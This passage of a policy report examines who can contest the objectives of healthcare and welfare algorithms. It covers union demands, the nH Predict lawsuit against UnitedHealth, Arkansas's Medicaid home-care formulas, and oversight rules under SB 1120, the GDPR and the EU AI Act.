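National Nurses United has led more than 20 protests demanding a say in how hospitals use AI and protection from discipline for nurses who override it, UNB reports. That protection would make it safer for nurses to override AI in individual cases. The union's California affiliate has gone further, asking that workers be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed", in a statement quoted by 404 Media. This would give workers something close to a veto. Neither demand binds a hospital until it becomes part of a contract or a law.

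US labour law gives unions some basis for contesting an AI system's objectives. An employer must bargain with them in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, though it doesn't have to agree to anything. Timpani plainly affects hours. A union would have a weaker claim to bargain over which patients count as "yes" cases in a sepsis model, because that mainly affects patients.

Unions outside hospitals have won contract terms on AI and other new technology. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, Hollywood studios can't require a writer to use AI software and must disclose when material they give a writer came from AI. Culinary workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology that year, along with training and severance pay. These duties are enforceable, but they protect the workers' own jobs and choices. Neither contract lets workers change the objectives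 of a company's system.

Employers can also invite staff to take part. Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help shape AI investments and the design of tools. Their involvement may improve many tools, and it can influence a system's objective before anyone builds the system. But unless a scheme is part of a contract, the employer can ignore workers' recommendations or end the scheme. Nurses at HCA, one of Diaz's examples, still say that Timpani ignores them.

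Germany gives staff more power. Employers there need the agreement of the works council, a body elected by employees, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. When AI is involved, the council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. A works council could therefore hold up a tool like those in Kaiser's call centres until the employer changed what it measured. It would have much less power over an algorithm that passes over sick patients but doesn't monitor any employee.

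### Appeals and trust

Patients and benefit recipients can often appeal, but few do. In 2023, private insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so these results don't show that 80% of all refusals were mistakes. Still, nobody reviewed the other 2.8 million refusals, and some of them were surely mistakes too.

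A right of appeal also does little to make people trust an automated system. Researchers in Germany and France asked more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK to choose between a welfare decision made by a person after, for example, eight weeks and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly (Max Planck Society, *Automatically disadvantaged*, 2025).

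The appeal in the survey was hypothetical, and people might trust a real one more after seeing a neighbour win. The survey also measured trust, not whether appeals correct mistakes. But recipients' reluctance makes sense, since an appeal takes time and they may have no money while they wait. People who weren't on benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An official who designs an appeal process without asking recipients could easily make the same error.

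### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies had used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when coverage should end.

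nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how much care the patient will need. That can be useful for planning. But according to internal documents that the news site STAT obtained and Potter describes, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

In a hypothetical case, five patients look alike in the records but need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of care. The average is 20, so a model that predicts 20 days for each is as accurate as the records allow. But if the insurer treats that average as a limit and ends coverage at day 20, two patients lose five and ten days of care that they need. The 1% target would have left staff less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day stay if it applied to each patient, but if it applied to the average across many patients,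 staff could have offset longer stays with shorter ones.

The label may also be a problem. If the model learned from how long past patients stayed, it learned partly from when their insurers stopped paying. An expert would need the training data to check this.

#### What each side says

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the algorithm a tool that helps patients and care teams plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. If they are unsure whether insurance should cover a stay, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides.

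This division of labour formally gives domain experts the final decision. The main factual question in the case is whether they were free to exercise that authority, and the court hasn't answered it. A coordinator who fears discipline for a long stay could send more cases to the physicians, and a physician who sees the predicted date may be inclined to accept it.

The "90% error rate" that headlines often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint alleging that patients won about 90% of appeals. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure isn't an error rate for all denials. Patients win more than 80% of appeals across Medicare Advantage as a whole, so the figure is weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

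A US Senate investigation in 2024 provides better evidence. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and the nH Predict algorithm in 2019. But naviHealth's staff and policies arrived at the same time as the algorithm, so their effects can't be separated.

#### What the court has decided

Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims. The remaining claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth could therefore win by showing that its physicians decided, even if they relied on a poor estimate of need. If it lost, it could pay damages, word the promise more carefully and keep using the same algorithm.

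In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the lawsuit ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and name the board's members. But the judge let it withhold the algorithm's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, finding them irrelevant to a contract dispute. An expert would need those materials to examine the label, so the plaintiffs may learn what the developers intended but be unable to test the algorithm itself.

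The case is still at an early stage. On 1 September 2026, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, to which the company wanted to add the defence that courts can't award damages over prices filed with a regulator. The same order gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). Under a timetable from May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the judge to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)), more than four years after the complaint. These dates may have changed since September.

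### Liability as an incentive

A lawsuit can influence an objective even if no judge discusses it, because the prospect of paying damages can make a company choose more carefully. Individual appeals create very little of this pressure. If the complaint's numbers are true, then out of 10,000 denials, 20 people appeal and 18 win. If each denial saves the insurer a hypothetical $5,000, it pays back $90,000 and keeps $49.9 million.

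A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, can cover the other 9,982, but it may fail. If it has a one in five chance of success, the insurer would expect to lose money by wrongly denying care only if damages were more than about five times the savings. In the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs want compensation based partly on how much they overpaid for their insurance, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). That amount might be much smaller than the cost of the care.

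Liability also affects who has a reason to fix a bad objective. If a hospital's vendor chooses a bad label and the law holds only the physician responsible, the vendor has little reason to fix it. The physician has a strong reason to be careful, but can only override one case at a time. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the American Medical Association's argument that developers, healthcare organisations and physicians should each be responsible for the part they control. The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in spreading the blame, but the principle is sound. Applied to objectives, the principle would place most of the liability on whoever chose or approved the label.

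Developers who fear lawsuits may also stay with the label everyone else uses, even when another fits the purpose better, because the common label is easier to defend. The cost label in the care management algorithm was common in its industry, which would have made it easier to defend in court.

### Arkansas and the hours of care

For decades, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should get. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which grouped people by their answers to an assessment and assigned each group a number of hours. The federal government had approved the state's new home care program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

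The formula applied to about 8,000 people. Some with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost 20% to 50% of their hours, according to TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025). Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who fought the cuts and later founded TechTonic Justice, said about half of those eligible had lost hours (KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*). State officials replied that a substantial share had gained hours and that nurses could be biased. The recipients answered that the state had no evidence of this bias and no data on how many people had gained or lost hours, according to a Verge article reposted as Templeton Watch's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018).

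The legal challenge revealed errors that recipients couldn't have found on their own. The software mishandled cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The state could have fixed this bug without changing the formula's aim. Another fault was harder to classify. Because one person was an amputee, an assessor recorded that they had no foot problems. The answer was true and the formula used it as designed, but anyone who had helped an amputee get out of bed would have known the question was wrong.

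A disagreement about the objective lay behind both faults. The formula gave similar hours to people with similar answers, while the nurses had tried to judge what each person needed in their own home. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two nurses can disagree about the same patient, but the state could be perfectly consistent and still give everyone in a group too few hours.

Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting the formula, and barred the state from using the formula until it properly adopted new rules (Associated Press (2018)). This helped every recipient, including those who never complained. But the ruling concerned how the state had adopted the formula, so in principle officials could have given proper notice and used the same formula again.

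The state couldn't easily go back to relying on nurses either, because a federal official told it that they may not use discretion in allocating hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. In 2019 the state introduced a simpler system that still used algorithms. The new system classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to a later instalment of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Three of them sued. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and to change its procedures to avoid cutting benefits improperly, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

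The first lawsuit gave recipients the power to withdraw a system, which few of the committees and boards in earlier cases had, but neither they nor the judge could write a better one. The same officials chose the replacement, and recipients had to start their challenge again.

### What the law gives people power over

Several recent laws require a person to be involved in automated decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must use the patient's history and circumstances, not only group data. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance, and state regulators can inspect the software.

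The rule about group data comes closest to constraining the objective, because it bars the simplest version of "patients like you stay 19 days". An insurer could probably satisfy it by adding facts about the patient to the same prediction. The rule about physicians determines who signs a refusal, but not how carefully they read the case. A separate lawsuit alleges that Cigna, another insurer, let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. SB 1120 would also have done little for someone like Lokken, even in California, because federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

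Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the article by adding a person who just accepts the score. But an applicant who wins still gets only a new decision about their own loan. Under Article 35, organisations assessing risky data processing should seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which at least allows an earlier discussion of the system's aim.

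The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in welfare, hiring, credit and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

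Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The assessment is a good time to question the system's objective, but a deployer can complete it without anyone's consent and by describing the system's purpose, without defending the choice of label the system is trained to predict.

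These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as welfare and credit, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Provision | Who gains a power or has a duty | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | Physician reviewing a claim | One patient's care |
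| GDPR, Article 22 | Person affected | One automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | One output, or a stop |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using the system | Suspension if it finds a risk |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | An assessment before first use |

Only the duty to suspend clearly affects everyone a system makes decisions about, and that duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that chose to use the system. A deployer that wants a better objective may also hesitate to change the system, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

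Regulators have more reach, because Article 82 of the AI Act lets national authorities require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, which could include a wrong objective. Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, though the authority decides what to do with the complaint. The Article 82 power is promising, but authorities will need someone to tell them which outcomes a label leaves out. New York's regulators needed the same help before they acted on the care management algorithm.

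### Is human oversight a false comfort?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and struggle to judge its quality. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can point to the person in charge of the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, although someone else chose the system.

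Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. This would open the algorithm's objective to discussion before launch, which a rule about overriding outputs does not do.

The evidence on overrides is more encouraging than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny County's workers corrected many faulty scores, and social workers in a randomised trial protected more children when they could see a score and were free to ignore it. Both groups had their own sources of information, which supports Green's demand that agencies test arrangements rather than assume they work. But neither group's overrides changed what its tool predicted, so his worry about false comfort still applies.

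Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), that a person may be involved not only to catch errors but also to explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity or slow the process down. A caseworker who rarely corrects a score could still do those other jobs well, so Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify the person's job and provide what it requires. This is a fair objection to judging oversight by accuracy alone, but it helps with a wrong objective only if lawmakers make questioning the objective one of the jobs.

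Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers can fail and proposes safeguards, such as having several people decide together, limiting their terms and allowing court challenges to their decisions. His approach could improve the oversight that the AI Act already requires, without waiting for the approval process that Green wants. Green's process would require more time and expertise than many small agencies have, but it would have given Amsterdam's city council an early say on Smart Check.
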